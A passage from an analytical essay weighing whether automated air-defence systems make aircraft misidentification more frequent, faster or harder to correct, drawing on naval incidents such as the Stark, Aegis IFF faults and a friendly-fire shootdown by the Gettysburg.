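Gunners, fighter pilots and commanders on the ground have all misidentified aircraft by eye or with simple radar, so a shootdown by an automated weapon is not by itself evidence that automation was to blame. The case of the frigate Sides suggests that automation did contribute, but the Sides was not under fire. The prediction that remains is narrower: automation makes such errors more frequent, faster or harder to correct.

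The published cases can't settle the question of frequency. They give the critics some support on speed, since the Soviet commanders had hours to decide and the Iranian operator reportedly had seconds. But much of that difference comes from the threat, because a crew expecting a cruise missile has very little time whatever equipment it uses. The Stark's crew, with the automatic gun on standby, also ran out of time.

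Crews using every kind of equipment were poor at correcting their mistakes during an engagement. The gunners off Sicily stopped too late, and the controllers over Iraq never intervened. In the Red Sea, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer overseeing the battle took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire, and by then the second missile had missed.

Automation makes a larger difference to how errors are corrected afterwards. A faulty program can endanger every ship that carries it, as the IFF fault in Aegis did, but programmers can also repair it on every ship. The Navy began repairing its IFF software across the fleet only after the Gettysburg had shot down one of the Navy's own jets. A gunner's mistaken expectation usually affects only the people around him, but each new crew has to learn for itself not to see what it expects.
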